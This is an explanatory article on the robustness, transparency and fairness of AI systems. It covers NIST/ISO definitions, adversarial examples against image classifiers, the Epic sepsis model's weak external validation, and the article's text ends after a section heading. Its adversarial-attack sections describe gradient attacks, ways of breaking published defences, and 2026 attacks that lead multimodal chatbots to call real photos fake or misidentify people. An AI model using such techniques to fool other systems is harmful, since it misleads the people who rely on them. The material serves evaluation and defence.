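# Whether AI is too fragile, opaque and biased to be trusted, and how robustness, transparency and fairness are tested in deployed systems

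## The criticism, and the standard meanings of robustness, transparency and fairness

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, drive taxis, match faces for the police and score applications for loans, jobs and welfare. Most of them use machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Critics commonly say that such systems break under small changes, that nobody can explain their answers, and that they treat some groups of people worse than others. They conclude that nobody should trust AI with important decisions. Engineers and regulators use the terms robustness, transparency and fairness for the properties a system would need to avoid these faults.

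The criticism, which took its familiar form in 2018 and 2019, targeted deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains large networks of simple connected units. The journalist Jason Pontin called it greedy, brittle, opaque and shallow in a 2018 essay for Wired. Douglas Heaven described in Nature in 2019 how easily people can fool it. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both professors at New York University, made the fullest case in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They argued that the field's successes had come in closed systems with fixed rules, whereas the real world is open-ended.

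Pontin later asked Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the four adjectives in an interview, Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*. "Greedy" means that deep learning needs a lot of data. A translation system for English and French can learn from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, but English and Swahili have no such archive. "Brittle" means that a small change can ruin the result, and "opaque" means that the system's conclusions come without explanations. "Shallow" responds to the word "deep", which refers only to the number of layers in the network. Marcus objected that a network learns which things tend to occur together but not why, so its statistics become unreliable when circumstances change.

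### How a model learns, and where the faults come from

A neural network turns numbers that stand for an input, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, into numbers that stand for an answer. It does this by multiplying and adding them, layer by layer, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses examples that people have labelled. For each one, the training program compares the network's output with the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough of these shifts, the outputs mostly match the labels. According to Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million weights, and its makers trained it on roughly a million images in about a thousand categories.

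This procedure does not determine what the network will do with inputs unlike its examples. Marcus showed this in 1997 with a simple task. He trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks learned their examples and returned some new even numbers correctly, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network would return 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so a network can always put 0 in the last place without making a mistake in training. "Return the number" and "return the number with its last digit set to 0" fit the examples equally well, and nothing in the training favored the one Marcus wanted. Adding more units or layers did not help.

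A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. It has caused failures in much larger networks too. Marcus cites an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages of text, after adding a distracting sentence to each passage. For example, one passage was about a Super Bowl quarterback, and the added sentence was about a fictional quarterback in a different game. The systems' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In another of Marcus's examples, a program that was good at the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

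Opacity comes from the same process. What a network has learned is spread across millions of weights. Each weight is identified only by its position in the network, unlike the parts of a hand-written rule, which have names that another programmer can read.

Bias can enter because training favours anything that helps to predict the labels. If the labels record the choices of managers who preferred men, a network that prefers men will fit the labels better. Bias can also enter when one group supplies few of the examples, because errors on that group barely affect the average error that training reduces. In the newspaper article *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) pointed to a program for vetting Amazon's job applicants that systematically discriminated against women.

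So one method of learning makes all three faults possible, but the method alone does not determine how large they are in a particular system.

### From the faults to the conclusion

Marcus and Davis ended their article by arguing that either society could keep the current kind of AI and greatly restrict what the machines may do, or researchers could change course and build machines that grasp time, space and causality from the start. They wrote that anything else "would be too risky."

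Developers have since built much bigger networks of broadly the same kind and given them more to do, an approach that Marcus and Davis had ruled out. As a result, some of the article's evidence is out of date. Marcus and Davis complained that Google could not answer the question "Did George Washington own a computer?", which current language models answer easily. But their best argument never depended on what AI could not do in 2019.

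That engineering argument appears in a book extract published with The Economist's interview with Marcus, *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*. Engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton make sure that it can carry five. Makers of car parts and aircraft have to show that their products work within a stated tolerance. Marcus and Davis wrote that machine learning had no procedure for giving such a guarantee. They compared it to a manufacturer whose engine works 95% of the time but who cannot say at what temperatures it is safe to run. In the interview, Marcus treated this lack of validation as a more important problem than the lack of explanations. He said that developers try a system in a range of circumstances and hope it will work, but that success in ordinary circumstances gives little assurance about extraordinary ones. For example, a self-driving car that copes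 with highways may fail on a crowded street in a snowstorm.

Marcus and Davis denied that anyone knows even roughly how often, or when, machine learning systems make mistakes. This is a stronger claim than that AI makes mistakes. Every tool and human expert makes mistakes, and people sensibly rely on them anyway because they have some idea of how often and when to expect them.

Even so, these faults justify distrusting an AI system only if four conditions hold. The fault has to be present in the system under discussion, since a fault shown in one network may not exist in another. It has to be big enough to matter for the job. Marcus and Davis themselves accept this, since they think 90% reliability is fine for tagging people in personal photos but not nearly enough for police looking for suspects. The failure also has to happen in conditions that users will meet, or that are likely enough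 to plan for. Finally, safeguards such as a backup system, a human check or a narrower range of uses have to be inadequate.

If people refuse to rely on an AI system, the decision usually goes to a person, whose judgment may also change with small details, be hard to explain and favour some groups. In those cases, a critic has to show that the system does no better than the person, and listing the system's errors is not enough to do that.

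Fragility and bias do harm directly, by producing wrong or unfair answers, whereas opacity may not. Marcus allowed in 2018 that opacity might not matter if systems were robust and self-contained enough. On this view, opacity is a problem mainly because it makes fragility and bias harder to find and fix.

### The NIST and ISO definitions

Whether a system has these faults depends on how they are defined. The most convenient source of agreed definitions is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement, published it. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Its definitions are in a chapter on what makes a system trustworthy, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).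 Several of them come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together write international technical standards.

NIST defines validity in terms of validation, which in ISO's wording means confirming by objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A system can therefore be valid only for particular uses. For example, validating a model for sorting holiday photographs does not show that it is valid for police use.

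Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Accuracy is how close a system's results are to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Reliability assumes fixed conditions, while robustness concerns what happens when they change. Saying that an engine works 95% of the time is useless as a measure of reliability because it leaves out the conditions.

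NIST extends robustness beyond the ISO wording to include uses that nobody anticipated, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimise harm to people. This aim is sensible but hard to test, since a tester cannot list settings that nobody has thought of. NIST's framework places adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model get them wrong, under security, although it notes that resilience against such attacks is related to robustness.

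People often use transparency, explainability and interpretability as if they were one thing. NIST separates them by the question each can answer:

- Transparency concerns what happened. It is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it, including people who do not know that they are dealing with one.
- Explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and so requires some account of the mechanism.
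- Interpretability concerns why the system gave this output, and what the output means to the person using it.

A company could be very transparent, publishing its training data, its test results and every weight in its network, and a customer might still not know why the system turned down an application. This information is useful, though. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

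NIST defines fairness less precisely than robustness or transparency. It says fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity" and involves addressing harmful bias and discrimination, but that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions differ between cultures and applications. It is more definite about bias, which it divides into three categories. Systemic bias is present in data sets, in organisations' practices and in the wider society that uses AI. Computational and statistical bias often stems from samples that do not represent the population. Human-cognitive bias arises when people interpret a system's output and fill in missing information, for example when an official treats a rough score as conclusive. All three can occur without prejudice. Removing bias does not guarantee fairness, since a system whose predictions are balanced across ethnic groups may still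 be unusable for people with disabilities.

NIST leaves the choice of metrics for each property, and the precise values a system must reach on them, to human judgment. It therefore sets no fairness criterion, meaning a measurable condition on how a system's results or errors may differ between groups. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other properties because it considers them a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system that does its job badly is therefore not trustworthy, even if it is transparent or performs equally badly for everyone. NIST also expects trade-offs, for instance between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and offers no formula for settling them.

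These definitions may change. NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023, and its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists that version as under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The definition of fairness seems the most likely to change, since it includes the term "equity". The ISO wording on accuracy, reliability and robustness also appears in the international standards, so a change to NIST's text would not affect it there.

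### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on it. Either can exist without the other. People may trust a fluent chatbot that does not deserve it, and nurses may ignore an alarm that is nearly always right. The criticism is about trustworthiness, so surveys of how people feel about AI do not answer it.

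NIST itself blurs this distinction in one place, where it says that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding. The effect should depend on the system, because understanding a bad one should lower confidence.

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), which supplies several of NIST's definitions, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where "verifiable" covers both being measurable and being provable by objective evidence. This matches Marcus and Davis's complaint that nobody could verify how machine-learning systems would perform. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system that nobody can verify is not trustworthy, however well it works. The word "expectations" is a weakness in the definition, because a lender and the people it turns away are both stakeholders in a credit-scoring system and may expect very different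 things from it. Fairness is not among the fifteen characteristics that ISO/IEC lists as examples of what trustworthiness may include.

Some people object to the idea of trustworthy AI on philosophical grounds. They argue that trusting someone means counting on that person's goodwill or sense of obligation, which is why a breach of trust is a betrayal and not just a disappointment. A lift that breaks down hasn't betrayed anyone. On this view, only people can deserve trust, and calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the companies and officials who should answer for it.

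The usual reply accepts most of this. "Trust" in the full sense may apply only to people, but people also rely on lifts, bridges and medicines, and whether that reliance is justified or reckless depends on the evidence. The ISO/IEC definition covers products, technology and data as well as organisations, and it does not require a machine to have goodwill. The criticism is still right about responsibility, because a person or organisation chose the system, decided what it was for and judged the evidence sufficient, and can be held to account in a way that the system cannot.

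### Error rates, thresholds, base rates and calibration

An invented example can introduce the few measures needed to judge the evidence. Suppose a lender has a model that predicts each borrower's chance of defaulting. To test it, the lender scores 100 borrowers, lends to all of them, and waits to see who repays.

| Predicted chance of default | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
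| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| All borrowers | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. Here 20 of the 100 borrowers defaulted, so it is 20%.

To turn predictions into actions, someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm, reports a match or flags a person. If the lender sets it at 50%, the system flags the ten borrowers in the top row. Two of those ten were among the 80 who repaid, so the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags) is 2 in 80, or 2.5%. The system misses 12 of the 20 who defaulted, so the false negative rate (the share of actual positives that it misses) is 60%.

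Now the lender lowers the threshold to 20% without changing the model. The system flags 40 people and misses 3 of the 20 defaulters, so the false negative rate drops to 15%. The false positive rate rises to 23 in 80, about 29%. Which threshold is better depends on how much a bad loan costs compared with turning away a good customer, and customers may weigh the two errors differently from the lender.

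Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between the thresholds. The system is right about 86 borrowers with the high threshold and 74 with the low one, but a useless system that never flagged anyone would be right about 80.

Base rates are a common source of confusion, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many borrowers default. With the low threshold, 17 of the 40 flags are correct, or 42.5%. Suppose the lender takes the system to a wealthier town where only 2% of borrowers default, and both error rates stay the same. Among 1,000 borrowers, the system catches 17 of the 20 who default, but it also flags about 282 of the 980 who repay. Fewer than 6% of its flags are now correct. The share fell because defaulters are rarer in this town, not because the model got worse.

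The error rate also depends on what counts as a case. Marcus and Davis reported that Amazon's facial recognition system compared all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and found 28 matches when there should have been none. If each match involved a different member, the system misidentified about 5% of the members. It also made over 13 million comparisons, so its error rate per comparison was about two in a million. Both figures are correct, though the first is closer to what a member of Congress would want to know. Neither means much without the threshold at which the system reported a match, which Marcus and Davis do not give.

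A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated. Of the ten borrowers it gave an 80% chance of default, eight defaulted, and the probabilities in the other two rows also match the outcomes. Calibration is measured on the scores, so moving the threshold does not affect it. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every borrower a 20% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated for these 100 people but would not help the lender tell them apart.

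### What a test needs

With these tools, a claim such as "the system is robust" or "the system is unfair" can be stated so that a test could show it to be false. The ISO definition of validation contains two of the four parts needed, a requirement tied to a specific use and objective evidence that the system fulfils it. The other two, which NIST leaves to human judgment, are a measure and a threshold on that measure. This threshold is the pass mark for the system as a whole, not the score at which the system flags an individual.

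The lender might require the system to catch most bad loans without turning away many good customers. The lender would measure the false negative and false positive rates, and might set limits of 20% and 30% before seeing the results. A fairness requirement would need its own measure and limit, perhaps a maximum gap in false positive rates between two groups of borrowers. NIST suggests breaking results down by segment of the data, because an average can hide a group for whom the system works badly.

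The evidence has to come from the conditions in which the system is used, and there has to be enough of it. NIST asks for test sets that are realistic and representative of those conditions, and for external validity, meaning results that hold beyond the setting in which the developers trained the system. With the low threshold, the lender's system missed 3 of 20 defaulters, which passes the 20% mark. But a result from so few defaulters is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the lender would need to test several hundred more borrowers to tell whether the system is good or passed by chance.

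## Image classifiers that fail when a picture is slightly changed

Researchers first measured brittleness by testing image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "truck". Most of their experiments use public collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories).

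### The first adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. They succeeded with every picture they tried on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one illustration, a network labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich".

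Random changes did much less harm than deliberate ones. On a scale where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits almost unreadable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

The altered pictures also fooled networks other than the one used to make them. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool the first network, but none of the digits altered with somewhat stronger random noise. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture on one network and use it against another without knowing that network's inner workings.

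In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) changed each colour value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a neural network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

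Goodfellow and his co-authors explained this with arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in a picture by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each number that has a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers the rest by the same amount, every change raises the total, which grows by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03.

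Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more complicated than this, behave similarly enough for the same trick to work. They called criticism of deep networks for this weakness "somewhat misguided", because simpler classifiers share it and, unlike deep networks, cannot in principle learn to resist the trick.

### Accuracy in the worst case

These experiments led to a definition of robustness that a tester can apply. The tester picks a maximum distance, ε (epsilon), between the original picture and the altered one. A picture passes only if the model labels it correctly and would still do so after every change within that distance. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass.

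Researchers commonly measure the distance in two ways. One is the largest change to any single colour value. With this measure, an ε of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The other, called L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on L2 distance allows a big change to a few values or a small change to many.

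Nobody can try every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and with an ε of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings. Attackers use the gradient instead. In training, the gradient is a list of how the network's error would respond to a small increase in each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates the same list for the picture's colour values, and changes each value in the direction that increases the error.

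Goodfellow's method takes a single step of this kind. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and trims any change larger than ε back to ε. Neither method is certain to find the most harmful change, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the true figure.

### Adversarial training

The most durable defence is to train the network on altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this as a contest in which the attacker chooses the change that makes the error as large as possible, and the trainer chooses the weights that make this largest error as small as possible. On CIFAR-10 their procedure worked as follows:

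1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures and shift each one randomly within an ε of 8/255.
2. Attack the current network with seven gradient steps, each changing a colour value by 2/255, while keeping the total change within ε.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making fresh alterations because the network has changed.

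The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 95.2% for the same design of network with ordinary training. This is partly because a network has to learn a more complicated boundary between categories to keep a margin around every picture. Small networks could not learn such a boundary and ended up giving every picture the same label.

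### Defences that failed under stronger tests

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor. Many researchers took failed attacks as evidence of robustness when the attacks were poor. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples still existed.

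For instance, a defence might clean up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned picture looks nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the step normally but calculate the gradient as if it did nothing. Other defences altered the picture at random, which the attacker could overcome by averaging over many draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, and accuracy fell to 0% for four of them. Mądry's adversarial training still had 47% accuracy under attack.

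Some of these failures were detectable without a new attack. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can replace it entirely, so the attack should succeed every time. If it still fails on some pictures, the attack is flawed.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more published defences, even though the inventors had tested them against tailored attacks. They concluded that such tailoring cannot be automated and that each defence needs an attack designed by hand.

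Robustness results are hard to compare because some testers try harder than others to break a model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a common minimum test. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

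RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its maintainers restrict entry to keep out defences that merely hide the gradient, such as those that rely on randomness. They also accept results from tailored attacks and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

| Pictures and allowed change | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
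| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normally trained network | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories), 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard date from 2024. Its top model classifies about 94 pictures in 100 correctly, and an attacker can make it misclassify about 20 of those. That is a big improvement on Mądry's method, though it took a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic training pictures. Tailored attacks still matter. The second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but a tailored attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

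The table understates the loss in ordinary accuracy, at a single percentage point, because the normally trained network in the first row is much smaller than the leader. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average the robust models lost 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the pairings were only approximate, but all 30 on ImageNet were exact, so the ImageNet figure is the most reliable. Only two robust models beat their normally trained counterparts, both by less than half a point. Bunzel also gives a gap of 17.9 points on ImageNet, measured against the best ordinary classifier of any design, but this includes the effect of a better design as well as that of robustness.

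Losing 8 points of accuracy on ordinary images may be reasonable for a user who expects attacks, but otherwise it means extra mistakes every day for very little benefit.

### Certified robustness

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand better attacks invented later. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a guarantee. Their system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change can only slightly alter how many copies get each label, because the noise is far larger.

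They proved that the label stays the same for every change with an L2 distance smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon", then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

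The reason for the formula is easy to see in this example because there are only two labels. Changing the picture by a distance d shifts all its noisy copies by d. Cohen and his co-authors worked out which classifier would lose the most "panda" labels from such a shift. Its share of "panda" labels falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). This share reaches one half at d = 0.64, and with any larger change "gibbon" could become the more common label.

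A radius of 0.64 is small. On the 0 to 255 scale for colour values, it allows a change of 163 steps to one value, about 5 steps to each of 1,000 values, or less than half a step to each of the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet picture. RobustBench's ImageNet test lets the attacker move every value by 4 steps, a total distance more than nine times as large. Even at a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for only 49% of ImageNet pictures, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they could certify 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

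The certificate does not cover larger changes, which include most rotations, blurs and snow effects, because these alter many pixels at once. It also does not show that the label is right, because a classifier can keep giving the same wrong label when the picture changes slightly. Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is false.

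The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes attacks on certified defences, including the Shadow Attack. The proof behind a certified defence covers only changes within a certified radius. An attacker who goes outside that radius does not contradict the proof, but can still fool a user who took "certified" to mean safe.

Mathematical proof also has a large role in international standards for testing robustness. ISO/IEC 24029 is about assessing the robustness of neural networks. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the European edition of Part 1, gives background on existing assessment methods. Part 2, whose draft European edition is CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, deals with formal methods, meaning proofs that cover every input in a defined set. Under Part 2, an assessor selects a suitable formal method, applies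 it and manages its use to prove that a network has a stated robustness property.

The assessor therefore needs a precise property to prove, for example that no change of up to 2/255 alters the label. Cohen and his co-authors reported in 2019 that exact proof methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, a size too small for ImageNet. Randomised smoothing avoided this limit because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

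### Blur, noise and weather

Most pictures that go wrong in daily use are spoiled by ordinary causes, such as a dirty lens or snow, not by an attacker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test of how well networks handle such damage. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures, including motion blur, frost, fog, low contrast and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity. They asked developers not to train on these kinds of damage, so that the test would measure how well a network handles damage that is new to it.

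Robust accuracy depends on the single most harmful change, which an attacker has to design for a particular network, whereas ImageNet-C averages results over damage that isn't tailored to any network. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found, for example, that a defence attackers had already broken still made a network steadier under ordinary disturbances.

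Their main result was that years of progress on clean pictures had carried over only partly to damaged ones. They compared AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 boom, with the later ResNet-50. On clean pictures ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but on damaged pictures it made 77% as many on average, including 57% for brightened pictures and 89% for pictures blurred as if through frosted glass. The newer network was no more robust than the old one when measured by how far accuracy fell from its level on clean pictures.

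These figures come from old networks, and developers have since trained far larger models on far more varied pictures. The figures are evidence about how to test classifiers, but they are a poor guide to how well a 2026 model classifies foggy pictures.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Many current chatbots accept pictures as well as text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six such models without access to their weights. They deliberately altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, by at most 8/255 per colour value. They then asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic and counted how often it called the event fake.

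| Model | Share of answers calling the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

The eight hand-picked photographs show that the weakness found in 2013 still existed in 2026, in much more capable systems and with changes no larger than those in the CIFAR-10 tests. Eight are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

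A larger experiment used 90 altered portraits of ten celebrities. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both refuse to identify people in pictures, a restriction that was an effective safeguard here. Letting a model search the web may not protect it, since an altered picture of Donald Trump also made Google's reverse image search return results about Elon Musk.

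### Do rare, deliberate changes matter?

An obvious objection to research on adversarial attacks is that few people ever encounter one. Zhang and his co-authors concede that critics have "reasonably asked: so what?" A vandal who wants a car to misread a road sign can simply put a sticker on the sign. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a network could still read half the digits under random noise many times stronger than an adversarial change, which suggests that a camera is very unlikely to produce an adversarial example by accident.

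Researchers usually reply that the attacks matter because they reveal how a model works. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive but fake front, because they work on natural pictures but fail on altered ones. If adding a faint pattern makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, the network was not relying on the features that distinguish a panda.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the adversarial changes made for many different networks reveals recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog. So at least some of what sways a network is the kind of feature that a person would also use, but far too faint for a person to notice. This counts against the idea that networks respond only to meaningless patterns, but is consistent with the narrower claim that they give great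 weight to details people would ignore.

Such details can cause errors even without an attacker if they change when a system is used in a new setting, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner. Robust accuracy is a poor estimate of that risk because it measures how the system responds to changes that almost never occur naturally. Testing the system on pictures from the new setting measures the risk more directly.

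The objection also assumes that attackers have little to gain, which depends on who supplies the pictures. In a factory where a fixed camera inspects bolts, nobody has much reason to tamper with the images, so the right test is average performance under dust and poor light. A chatbot that checks photographs on social media takes pictures from anyone, including people who want it to be wrong. Its users see a confident answer about an ordinary-looking photograph, with no sign that anyone has altered it. The right test for such a chatbot is therefore its worst-case performance, and the models of early 2026 failed that test.

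## A sepsis alarm that did worse in hospitals than its maker reported

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It did worse on ordinary patients than its maker had reported, without anyone altering its inputs to fool it, as attackers do with pictures. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers at one of them published a large test.

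An early warning of sepsis could save many lives, because sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals and doctors find it hard to recognise at first. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour's delay in treatment.

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression, which is a formula that gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds up the results. This version uses what is already in a patient's record, including orders for antibiotics, and produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between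 5 and 8.

Epic built its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

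### The area under the curve

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low.

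For example, the invented lender's 20 defaulters and 80 repayers make 1,600 possible pairs. The lender's model gives the defaulter the higher score in 1,137 pairs and the same score in 376. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (1,137 + 188) / 1,600, or 0.83, which is the top of Epic's range.

The AUC does not depend on the threshold or directly on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models. For the same reason, a hospital can't use it alone to work out how many of its alerts will be false. The AUC does depend on which patients are in the test. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, so including many patients with sprained ankles raises the AUC.

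### The Michigan test

External validation means testing a model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They used records of adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and identified sepsis with criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. The AUC for scores produced before sepsis began was 0.63.

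A summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, gives the main counts. There were 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. With a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all stays, or roughly 6,900. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Alert | No alert | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
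| No sepsis | about 6,100 | about 29,800 | 35,903 |
| All stays | about 6,900 | about 31,500 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its roughly 6,900 alerts, 843 were right, or 12%. This was only a little better than an alarm that picked 18% of stays at random, which would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases and been right in about 7% of its alerts.

A sepsis alarm also has to add something to what doctors already notice. Healthcare Innovation reports that 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time; the other 660 had. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% received timely antibiotics. Clinicians therefore treated about two-thirds of the sepsis cases promptly, while the model flagged one-third. It flagged about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late, whom an alarm might have helped most.

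### Why the reported accuracy did not carry over

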